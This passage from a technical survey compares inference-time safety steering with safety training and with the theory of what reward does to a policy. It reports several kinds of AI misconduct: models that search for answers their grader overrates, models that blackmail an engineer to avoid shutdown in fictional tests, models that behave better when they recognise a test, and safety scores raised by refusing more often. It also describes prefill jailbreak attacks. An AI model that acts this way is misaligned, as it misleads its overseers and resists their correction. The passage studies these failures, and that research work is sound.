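Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, which is usually true of long answers from a real model. In the cleaning example, the formula overestimates the KL divergence. It keeps growing with n, but even a system that always returns H has a KL divergence of only 1.20 from the reference policy.

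Beirami and colleagues also proved that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1), assuming that the same reward model is used to choose and judge the answers. At n = 64 the limit is 98%, but WebGPT's best-of-64 answers won only 68% of human comparisons. Some of that gap reflects disagreement among raters, and the rest reflects errors in the reward model. At large n, those errors can reduce the true quality of the chosen answers.

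Best-of-n generates n answers to every question and scores each one with the reward model, for as long as the product runs. Reinforcement learning takes more computation at the start but adds none when the model answers questions later. Servers can generate the n samples in parallel, so the delay need not grow n-fold. But the system can't show the first word until it has finished and scored every sample, whereas chatbots normally display text as they write it.

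*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes saving time by stopping at the first acceptable answer. Stopping this way requires a score whose zero separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, such as the cost in Safe RLHF, because a reward model trained on pairs of answers can only rank them. With a perfect grader, the system in the cleaning example would find a safe answer after 1.4 draws on average.

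### Scoring answers before they are finished

Other methods intervene while the policy is still writing. ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li published in 2024, considers the most likely next tokens at each step and gives each one a score:

score = log(reference probability of the token) + w × r(x, the answer so far plus the token).

The system then picks the token with the highest score. The number w sets how strongly the reward model steers.

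However, the reward model learned from complete answers. Rashid and colleagues proved that such a model can fit its training data perfectly and still give an unfinished answer any score, because the training loss compares only finished ones. In the extreme case, it returns zero until the last token, so the system writes exactly what the unguided policy would have written until the answer is nearly over.

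Suppose the safe explanation and the harmful answer begin with the same list of dangerous combinations. Whether the answer is safe then depends on what follows the list, so a useful score for this opening is the probability that the policy will finish the answer safely, which is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.625. A *value function* estimates this kind of expected final score from an unfinished answer.

Rashid and colleagues instead trained a reward model on unfinished answers, treating every opening of a preferred answer as preferred. When GPT-2 summarised Reddit posts, their method reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.41 for a policy trained with PPO. On a dialogue task with Llama 2 7B, it scored −0.88, slightly below DPO at −0.79 and far below best-of-10 at 0.17. But with a reward model about a twentieth of the policy's size, it added 47% to the computation, while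 best-of-10 added 900%.

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) filter the policy's next tokens with a value function, a small network that uses the policy's internal activations to estimate the chance that the answer will end safely. The system rejects any token that would bring this estimate below a threshold c, and otherwise leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged.

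The choice of threshold matters a great deal. At c = 0.5 in the cleaning example, the shared opening passes and the first token of the gas instructions fails, so every answer that would have been harmful becomes a safe explanation. At c = 0.65, the opening itself fails and the system can only refuse. It then suppresses every safe explanation, which is 71% of the safe answers the policy would have given. With an exact value function, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe answers disrupted for a given prompt is at most

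c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p,

where p is the chance that the unfiltered policy answers safely. Here p is 0.7 and the limit is 80%. A learned value function can break this guarantee, so the researchers choose c by testing it on safe answers that they held back from training.

Tests of the filter included Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which their developers had already put through instruction training. In one comparison on three datasets, adding the filter raised harmlessness from the tuned policy's 84%, 76% and 86% to about 93% on each. However, the settings allowed the filter to disturb up to 45%, 85% and 65% of answers that were already safe. The Llama model that judged the results had also supplied the safety labels for training the value function, so the gains partly measure agreement with that judge.

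### Lagrangian Reward Augmentation

Any method that weighs helpfulness against harm needs to set how much each counts relative to the other. Safe RLHF learns this weight, λ, during training, but developers who steer a fixed policy have usually set it by hand. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) calculates it instead.

The method starts from the Safe RLHF problem, which is to maximise expected reward, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping expected cost at or below a limit τ. Solving this appears to require a search over all possible policies. But for any given λ, the formula for the optimal policy already supplies the answer, with r − λc in place of the reward. Only λ remains unknown. The researchers prove that the right value minimises a function of that one variable, called the dual function:

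g(λ) = β × average over prompts of log Z(x) + λτ,

where Z(x) is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the reference policy's answers to the prompt. The slope of g equals τ minus the average cost of the policy that λ produces. If that policy exceeds the limit, the slope is negative and λ has to rise. If it is under the limit, λ can fall. Because g is convex, a binary search finds the balance. In the cleaning example with β = 1 and τ = 0, it finds λ ≈ 0.38, the same price that Safe RLHF reaches, without changing any weights.

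The calculation needs only samples from the fixed policy. The researchers drew 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and scored all 40,000 answers with a reward model (r) and a cost model (c). Because real users' prompts may differ from the calibration set, the researchers repeated the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values as a cautious λ. The resampling took about two minutes. The score r − λc can then guide best-of-n or any token-by-token method.

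The method guarantees that the estimated λ is probably close to the true one, with an error that shrinks as the numbers of prompts and answers grow. At the true λ, the policy in the formula has an average cost equal to the limit, unless it already met the limit without a penalty. That policy is a distribution over whole answers, so the guarantee does not carry over to token-by-token decoding. Converting the policy exactly would require summing over every possible continuation at every step, and the researchers call λ a heuristic in that setting.

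Best-of-n works with whole answers but only approximates the formula. In the cleaning example, λ = 0.38 gives S a score of 2.38 and H a score of 2.25, so best-of-20 returns S almost every time. At λ = 0.33 the order reverses and it returns H almost every time, although the policy in the formula changes only slightly between these two values of λ. These jumps seem to average out over many prompts. In tests on Llama 3.2 3B, best-of-20 ended less than 0.15 below the limit wherever a penalty was needed and the limit was achievable.

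Meeting the limit is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The researchers trained their cost model only on comparisons, so a cost of zero doesn't mark the boundary between safe and harmful answers. They set τ at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, based on how each model scored before steering. A developer can't tell from either number what share of answers is harmful, and because the limit applies to the average, very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for a stricter guarantee, that an answer meets the safety constraint with probability one, but even this would cover only the harm that its safety model detects.

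### Steered policies against safety-trained ones

The same work includes one of the few direct comparisons with fine-tuned policies. On 1,024 test prompts, the researchers compared steered versions of Llama 3.2 3B with versions trained by Safe RLHF and by SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that uses safety labels. They scored the answers with separate reward and cost models, and again with GPT-4o-mini.

Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness under both kinds of evaluation. Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ was the best steering method. The scoring models rated it more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equal. The token-by-token methods did worse, and the scoring models rated all of them less helpful than the model before any safety work.

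GPT-4o-mini's judgments of best-of-20 answers also differed little between no harm penalty, the calibrated penalty and a much larger one. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the scoring models. This suggests that the judge was mostly rating general quality. That explanation is plausible, but the scoring models come from the same research tradition as the models that did the steering, so they are not a fully independent check. On this evidence, best-of-20 selection can match a form of safety training that needs few resources, but not the best form, and it requires generating twenty answers for each one that a trained policy writes.

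In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested steering on Llama 3 8B, a policy already trained for safety, while an attacker supplied the first words of a harmful answer. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 89.7% of one set of harmful prompts. With equal computation, best-of-n reduced this rate to 58.2%, but two more elaborate searches reduced it only to 75.8% and 79.4% because they called the reward model so often. The researchers then built a reward model that scores every possible next token in one call, which reduced the rate to 40.9%.

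They compared their system with DeepAlign, a policy trained specifically against this attack, only by reading examples. DeepAlign's refusals were repetitive, with 77% opening with the same sentence, while the steered answers were more varied and sometimes offered help. These differences are weak evidence of which system is safer. This experiment and the one by Einbinder and colleagues show more clearly that a grader makes an already trained policy safer, but neither shows that a grader can replace the training.

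### When the policy has nothing good to choose from

Selection can only return an answer that the policy has generated. With n samples, it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n. If the policy produces a safe explanation once in a thousand attempts, such an explanation will appear among 64 samples only about 6% of the time.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports tests that approach this limit. Without a penalty, best-of-20 sampling from Llama had an average cost of −3.50. Lowering the average to −4.00 required a penalty weight λ of 0.6, and −4.25 required 1.7. Reaching −4.50 required a λ of 17.4, which leaves helpfulness almost no influence. At −5.00 the search found no solution because the policy's samples were not safe enough.

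Defenders of selection can reply that a system can always stay safe by sending a prepared refusal when no sample passes. But the refusal is less useful than a safe answer, which training can make more likely. The two methods also work better together. After Safe RLHF with λ = 1, the policy gave the harmful cleaning answer 7% of the time, and best-of-4 with a perfect safety grader would reduce that to about one in 40,000. The policy trained only on helpfulness gives the harmful answer 61% of the time, and the same selection would still fail 14% of the time.

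Training can also reduce the variety of answers a reward model has to choose from. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model with reinforcement learning and tested it on programming contests. Its success rate with one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeded fell from 54.1% to 51.6%, because its attempts had become more alike. They did not measure safety, but if the effect carries over, a policy that has converged on one wrong response to a prompt will mostly repeat it, and drawing more samples will help less than the arithmetic above suggests.

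### When the safety grader makes mistakes

In a common design, a safety filter removes the answers it classifies as harmful, and a reward model picks the most helpful of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this design can fail even when the filter is accurate.

Suppose the filter misses one harmful cleaning answer in ten, at random. Then 3% of samples are harmful answers that pass, and the reward model scores them above all others. The system returns a harmful answer whenever its n samples include one that passes, which happens 11% of the time at n = 4, 39% at n = 16 and 86% at n = 64. Drawing more samples was meant to make the system safer, but here it makes harmful answers more likely. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the highest-scoring answers that pass are disproportionately harmful, the chance of returning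 a harmful one approaches certainty as n grows, however few harmful answers the filter lets through.

The effect was milder with real graders. The researchers drew 256 answers from a Qwen model to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Meta's Llama Guard 3, and ranked the remainder with the helpfulness reward model from Safe RLHF. They used a separate classifier to determine which answers were actually harmful. The share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256.

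With the same samples and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The ranking caused the whole difference, so a developer can't judge such a system by testing the filter alone. The researchers also tried a rule that stops selection from moving too far from the distribution of answers that pass the filter. The rule limits how much a larger n amplifies the filter's errors, but it can't remove those errors. With Skywork, it did slightly worse than ordinary selection, at 8.7%.

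### Training the policy to imitate selection

A developer can avoid generating n samples for every answer by training the policy to imitate the answers that best-of-n selects, a process called distillation. The simplest method is to collect those answers and fine-tune the policy on them. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta did this for Llama 2. Bagirov and colleagues describe later methods that match the whole best-of-n distribution or train on both the best and the worst samples. The best-of-n distribution is a well-defined target because an answer's new probability depends only on its old probability and its rank among the policy's other answers.

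If distillation works perfectly, one sample from the new policy is as good as the best of n from the old one. In the cleaning example, a policy that imitates best-of-4 with the combined score gives the safe explanation 94% of the time, with no grader present. This moves the system from the right-hand column of the table to the left. The grader's judgement is now in the policy's weights, so the developer can no longer correct it by replacing the grader and has to train the policy again.

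The developer can also keep the grader and use it to choose among several samples from the distilled policy. If that policy perfectly imitates best-of-4, choosing the best of four of its samples gives the same distribution as best-of-16 from the original policy, with a quarter as many samples to generate and score for each answer. The chosen answer is also just as likely to be one that the grader mistakenly scores too high.

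## The case for training safety into the policy

A system that returns whichever output its grader scores highest will sometimes return one that the grader has overrated. Best-of-n sampling finds overrated outputs only if they appear among its samples, but a policy that understood its grader and aimed for a high score could search for them deliberately. The argument for training safety into the policy is that developers should aim for a policy with no tendency to search for them.

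Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, made this argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He criticised a two-part plan. Developers first write an objective that captures what people want so exactly that a very capable AI could safely pursue it. They then train the AI to pursue only that objective. Alignment researchers call the first part outer alignment and the second inner alignment. Turner thinks both are unnecessary, and that either may be harder than the problem the plan was meant to solve.

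### An AI that works for its grade

Turner's main example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Its developers build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they succeed in making the AI care about high grades. Turner means by this that the AI's decisions depend on the grade. The AI therefore makes diamonds only while it can't think of a better way to get a high grade. If another plan would trick the grader into returning a larger number, the AI will choose it. An AI that cared about diamonds would have no reason to choose that plan, because the trick produces no diamonds.

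The argument depends on such tricks existing. Turner is 95% confident that they do, because there are exponentially many possible plans, a superintelligent AI would be searching through them, and real tasks have no precise test of success.

The case also depends on the grader being very hard to repair. Turner points out that researchers have failed to write a safe objective for human values, for making diamonds, and even for duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else. If the complexity of human values were the obstacle, the strawberry task should have been easy. He concludes that the difficulty lies in grading itself, since the grader must be right about every plan that a very capable AI might consider. A grader also has to run on a physical machine, and an AI that can alter the machine can raise the grader's output further, however well that output tracks good outcomes.

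These failures support Turner's criticism more strongly than his alternative. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI that cares about diamonds either, and he accepts that the failures don't show whether shaping an AI's motives is easy or hard.

The argument is about a policy's goals, so it does not rule out using a grader in training. It is also a weak objection to best-of-4 at deployment, where the search is short and raising the score is not the policy's goal. For RLHF, the important question is whether training a policy with a grader gives it the goal of getting a high grade.

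### What a reward does to a policy

Turner had argued earlier that year, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that it usually doesn't. The essay is about algorithms such as PPO, which InstructGPT used. In these algorithms, a reward changes the weights so that the rewarded action becomes more likely in similar situations. Suppose an agent gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Its network was presumably responding to the rubbish and the bin at the time, so training strengthens those responses. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped produce the action.

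On this view, a reward is a tool for shaping behaviour and doesn't have to describe the behaviour the trainer ultimately wants. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, which is only a step towards standing.

Turner's main evidence comes from people, whose brains also learn from reward. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to maximise the activity of his reward circuitry. Turner contrasts him with a patient described in a 1986 medical report, who could press a button to stimulate an electrode in her brain. She spent whole days pressing it and neglected her family. Human reward circuitry is therefore a grader that people can easily game, yet people who learned from it developed altruism and loyalty, which suggests that a flawed reward can produce good motives.

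The cleaning example shows how learning from a score differs from searching for a high one. The combined scores from Safe RLHF were 1 for the refusal, 3 for the safe explanation and 1 for the harmful answer. We can add a garbled string, G, which the reference policy writes once in a billion attempts and the grader mistakenly scores at 30. In the formula for the optimal policy, with β = 1, G has a product of 10⁻⁹ × e³⁰, or about 10,700, while the other three answers together have 11.4. The optimal policy writes G 99.9% of the time.

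Real training would almost certainly never reach that point. In a run that draws 31,000 answers, one for each prompt in InstructGPT's last step, the chance of producing G is about 3 in 100,000. If G never appears, training never rewards it, so the grader's enormous error has no effect and the policy moves towards giving the safe explanation 88% of the time. By contrast, a policy that searched for the top-scoring answer would write G every time.

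If the reference policy instead wrote G once in a thousand attempts, the same run would produce it about 31 times even at that fixed rate, and each reward would make it more common.

### How accurate the reward still has to be

In the comments on the reward essay, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, argued that training would often favour the motive Turner considers unlikely. A policy that picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than one that tries to do the task, so training should select for it. Christiano thought training would produce a policy that tries to do the task only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden applied this point to RLHF. Human ratings always differ a little from any other goal, so a model can almost always do slightly better by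 working out which answer the rater will score highest.

Turner's defenders reply that training can reinforce only what a policy tries. Wei Dai had suggested that a curious agent might notice its reward, wonder whether to increase it, and then become more inclined to do so because training favours that answer. Quintin Pope objected that the algorithm can't look ahead, so training has nothing to reinforce if the agent never acts on the idea. Daniel Filan answered a related version of Turner's argument by pointing out that training in a complicated environment should reward trying new things, which makes it harder to assume that the agent will never try this one.

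Much therefore depends on whether a policy reasons about its grader during training. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change his argument. This is a serious gap when the argument is applied to chatbots, because pretraining text includes a great deal about rewards, raters and AI training, so the model can reason about its grader from the first step of reinforcement learning. Experiments have since found policies that do pursue reward.

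Even if Turner is right about motives, the grader still has to be reliable. In comments on a draft of the later essay, Christiano said that a reward has to match human judgement only in the situations the agent can reach, and closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ. This is a much weaker requirement than judging every possible plan correctly, but it gets harder to meet as a policy improves, because a more capable policy can reach more situations and predict more of the differences.

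Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms inner and outer alignment, takes a similar position. Turner described it in an imagined dialogue that Hubinger accepted as a reasonable account of his views. In the dialogue, an overseer watches an AI solve mazes and rewards it for touching a gold coin. A fake video could fool the overseer, but this doesn't matter if the AI has come to care about gold coins. In practice, Hubinger expects the overseer to need more varied rewards to keep the AI from also learning to care about silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

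*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that a helper model is more likely to be exploited when it directly supplies the main system's training signal. Training safety into the policy doesn't remove this risk, because the usual methods still rely on a grader during training.

The silver coin also illustrates a problem for Turner's own proposal. A policy with a slightly wrong motive will competently pursue the wrong thing without needing to fool a grader. One reader who reviewed the later essay agreed that rewards work like a chisel, but concluded that this gives developers less control over the result and makes alignment harder. Turner says the main unsolved problem is predicting how an AI will generalise from its training. In a comment on the reward essay, Richard Ngo argues more modestly that developers don't need a full theory to expect that rewarding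 lies will produce less honest agents.

Turner's argument gives a strong reason not to want a policy that aims for a high grade, but much less reason to believe that ordinary training avoids producing one. Experiments are needed to find out whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations leads to good behaviour in others.

### Written principles

AI companies had begun training safety into policies this way by 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe two earlier methods that are close to their own work at OpenAI.

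Anthropic introduced the first, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written set of principles, and is then trained to produce the revised versions. Reinforcement learning then strengthens its adherence to the principles, with feedback from an AI grader, instead of people, that uses the principles to compare answers. In a 2023 follow-up, researchers found that even a single principle, "do what's best for humanity", could partly replace a list of specific faults to avoid.

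OpenAI introduced the second method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. It trains a model to reason through a written safety specification before answering. The model first learns from examples of such reasoning, then through reinforcement learning, where a grader with access to the specification scores its answers. Both methods use a grader in training, but the finished policy can answer without one.

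Anthropic still writes principles for its models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers its general-access Claude models, though the company notes that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Its researchers have also studied which documents to train a model on before or alongside training on its behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from tests in which models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They found that training on documents explaining why good behaviour is desirable worked better in new situations than training on demonstrations alone, and that some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning.

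In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a model reads synthetic documents about its specification between its initial training on raw text and its alignment training. Two models can then go through identical alignment training and adopt different values, depending on which specification they read about. This supports Turner's claim that a training signal doesn't determine a model's motives by itself. It also suggests a way to influence those motives without a grader, because the model is only learning to predict text at this stage.

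### Rewarding beneficial traits

Earlier researchers had found emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested directly whether rewarded good behaviour can spread in the same way, and how far.

They chose fifteen traits. Three concern honesty and oversight:

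- stating only what the evidence supports;
- making assumptions and uncertainty visible;
- accepting correction or shutdown.

Eight concern caution, fairness and the treatment of other people:

- planning for what could go wrong;
- keeping future options open;
- protecting the weaker party;
- resisting decisions based on prestige or dominance;
- applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places;
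- solving problems without harming or dehumanising anyone;
- reaching a goal without quietly breaking the rules;
- staying calm and firm in a conflict.

The other four are closer to ordinary usefulness:

- reading the user's situation correctly;
- fitting a lot of value into a short answer;
- taking initiative within limits;
- exploring alternatives before settling on one.

A language model wrote the training conversations, each combining a trait with one of twelve domains, including medicine, law, engineering and games. The trait of planning for what could go wrong, for example, might mean helping someone stop a medication safely or installing a risky firmware update in stages. The researchers asked for cases with competing values, uncertain facts or manipulative framing, so that neither generic helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be a good response. Each conversation came with criteria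 for judging the answer, and the reward was based on them.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored an average of 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406. The researchers then ran both models on 53 other benchmarks, some public and some internal to OpenAI, that were built independently of the trait conversations. They also trained three variants.

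| What made up the 5% | Tested on | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trait conversations from all domains | 53 independent benchmarks | 44 better; 30 significantly better, 3 significantly worse; average gain 9.1 points |
| Health conversations only | 19 benchmarks unrelated to health | 17 better; 14 significantly better, 1 significantly worse; average gain 11.3 points |
| All domains except health and science | 10 health and mental-health benchmarks | Gains similar to those with all domains |
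| All domains, but with a reward for general helpfulness | 10 representative benchmarks | No significant gain |

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from the model trained only on health conversations. One benchmark measures how well a model avoids cheating on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. The baseline scored 0.136 and the health-trained model scored 0.400. On a general test of misalignment, however, the two models scored 0.840 and 0.877, a difference small enough to be chance.

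The trait reward significantly improved scores on seven of the ten benchmarks. Training on the same conversations with a reward for helpfulness and following instructions produced none of these significant gains, as the last row of the table shows. What the policy learned therefore extended well beyond the answers its grader had scored, but it depended on the grader's criteria. This is evidence that the policy internalised safety behaviour, and that a good grader is important in training.

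How far the behaviour generalised is harder to judge, because many of the benchmarks measure honesty, which is also one of the traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this overlap and regard it as part of their hypothesis that many kinds of good behaviour depend on a few shared tendencies. Their data support this hypothesis only weakly. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests, the average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is above chance but low.

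### Refusals and recognising tests

A model could also improve its safety scores by refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests and 2.7% in everyday chats, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the baseline. To see whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers compared the two models only on requests that neither had refused. The trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

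But seven of those 20 tests measure the trained traits. On the other 13, the average gain is about 0.06. On four of those 13, which cover scheming, two kinds of deception, and compliance with OpenAI's behavioural specification, the change ranges from −0.003 to +0.016. These figures probably understate the benefit, because leaving out refusals also removes cases where refusing was right. Still, refusing more readily may account for much of any improvement on those four tests.

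The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. The researchers checked this on the 16 benchmarks built from real user traffic, which are harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups of benchmarks measure different things, so the difference in gains doesn't prove that the model recognised the artificial tests, but the 3.6-point gain is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

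Other checks were more reassuring. The trait-trained model did at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, mathematics, coding and following instructions. The researchers also used a second model to monitor the trait-trained model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, and the monitor was at least as reliable as it had been for the baseline. This is some evidence that the trait-trained model had not merely learned to hide what it was doing.

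### Whether the behaviour persists

Training safety into a policy is less useful if a hostile prompt can undo it. Jagadeesh and colleagues started conversations with instructions telling the model to play a harmful role, and measured the effect on five health and mental-health tests.

| Instruction | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
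| Give disallowed mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical role lowered the baseline's score by 64% and the trait-trained model's by 26%. Both models responded about equally to the helpful role, so the training hadn't simply made the policy ignore instructions. The comparison is fair because both models received the same amount of reinforcement learning. But it covers only two fixed harmful prompts, and an attacker who keeps changing the prompt until something works would be a harder test.

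The researchers also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and measured how far their scores fell.

| Test | Fall in the comparison model | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

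Fine-tuning made both models much worse at giving health advice, as intended, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour in the trait-trained model. However, the comparison model in this experiment had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the result preliminary and acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, so the experiment doesn't show that the traits were responsible. Fine-tuning has removed safety training from other models, so a comparison with a model that has had ordinary reinforcement learning is well worth running.

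Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that similar training could also lock in undesirable behaviour. If the criteria for a trait contained a mistake, the policy might retain it, whereas a developer can replace a separate grader at deployment without retraining the policy.

The trait-trained models were experimental, but Jagadeesh and colleagues write in a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog that the company also uses health data at several stages of its normal training. They report that models trained on a lot of this data do especially well on tests of alignment and safety, but they give no controlled comparison.

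### AlphaAlign and the least supervision

OpenAI's method needed written criteria for every training conversation. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to use almost no supervision. They argue that a language model already learns a great deal about what is harmful during its initial training, but that ordinary safety training often fails to use this knowledge and instead teaches the model to refuse when a request contains certain patterns.

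AlphaAlign asks the model to reason about whether a request is safe and then to answer. The only safety labels mark each training prompt as harmful or harmless. The reward has three parts:

1. The model gets a reward for using the required format, with the reasoning first and the answer after it.
2. A program checks whether the answer matches a list of standard refusals. A refusal adds to the reward if the prompt is harmful and subtracts from it if the prompt is harmless.
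3. On harmless prompts, a reward model compares several answers for helpfulness. Answers that beat the group's average get a bonus, and the others get nothing extra.

Nothing scores the content of the reasoning, so training strengthens it only because good reasoning tends to lead to the right decision. This is close to Turner's account of how a reward shapes a policy. Zhang and colleagues report a substantial improvement after fewer than 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, and became more resistant to unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Its general abilities stayed the same or improved.

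Such fast learning suggests that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge. The supervision is also very coarse. On a harmful prompt, a standard refusal gets the full safety score, while a careful answer that gives only the safe information gets no safety score.

On harmless prompts, the reward can be higher for a dangerous answer than for a safe one. Suppose the policy gives each of the three answers to the harmless cleaning question once, with the usual helpfulness scores of 0, 2 and 3. With a one-point penalty for wrongful refusal and no format reward, the refusal gets −1, the safe explanation gets 0.27 and the harmful answer gets 1.07. AlphaAlign then has the same fault as a reward based only on helpfulness, because its safety label describes the question and the danger is in the answer. A cost model that scored the answers could correct this, but it would need the kind of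 detailed supervision AlphaAlign was designed to avoid.

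## The claim that a trained policy is already a reward model

A third view is that a reward model and the policy trained on it contain the same information in different forms. Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper on DPO "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". If this view is right, the choice between keeping the judgement about safety separate from the policy and combining the two matters much less than the earlier arguments assumed. A developer could train the policy directly on comparisons and lose nothing by leaving out the separate reward model. The trained policy could even act as the grader at deployment, as it does in alignment-aware decoding.

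The mathematics behind this view is sound, but real training doesn't match it. Researchers disagree about why, and their explanations have different consequences for safety.

### Deriving DPO

The formula for the optimal policy starts with a reward and gives the policy that training on it would produce. Rafailov and colleagues run the formula backwards, to find the reward that would have produced a given policy. Dividing both sides by the reference probability, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

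r(x, y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z(x),

where π(y) is the trained policy's probability of answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference policy's.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer to that prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards. When one reward is subtracted from the other, the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

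r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B)).

Substituting this difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))).

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to comparisons, except that the scores come from the policy's probabilities. The policy's implicit reward for an answer y is β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which is positive if training has made y more likely and negative if it has made y less likely.

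We can check this claim with the cleaning example. With λ = 1 and β = 1, the combined scores from Safe RLHF were 1, 3 and 1, and the optimal policy's probabilities were 0.048, 0.881 and 0.072.

| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | Implicit reward | Implicit reward + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (refusal) | 0.200 | 0.048 | −1.43 | 1.0 |
| S (safe explanation) | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.57 | 3.0 |
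| H (harmful answer) | 0.300 | 0.072 | −1.43 | 1.0 |

The implicit reward of S is 2.0 higher than that of H, the same as the difference between their combined scores. Someone who had only the two policies could therefore work out that the reward behind them favoured S over H with a probability of 88%. They would need both policies, because the trained policy gives H more often than R even though the two answers have the same implicit reward. It does so only because the reference policy also gave H more often.

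The implicit rewards are all too low by 2.43, the value of the missing log Z. This doesn't affect training, because rewards that differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent in the form of an implicit reward.

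The missing constant does matter to a developer who wants a safety grader. A policy's probabilities always add up to one, so if training changes them at all, at least one answer gets a positive implicit reward, even when every possible answer to the prompt is harmful. Like the reward from any model trained only on comparisons, the implicit reward can rank answers but has no equivalent of the cost model's zero.

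Each step of DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Suppose raters choose S over H 88% of the time. Once the gap in implicit reward reaches 2.0, each comparison that S won has a weight of 0.12 and each that H won has 0.88. The updates in the two directions then balance, and training settles at the gap that a separate reward model would have learned. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as existing methods, including PPO.

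### Why a separate reward model should add nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why the strongest language models still tend to come from the longer procedure with a separate reward model. They compare offline training, which fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons, with online training, which first fits a reward model and then uses it to score new answers from the policy.

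In theory, a separate reward model is an unnecessary step. It learns from the same comparisons that could train the policy directly, so it can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lack. Sampling new answers and scoring them with the reward model adds no such information either, because no person looks at them.

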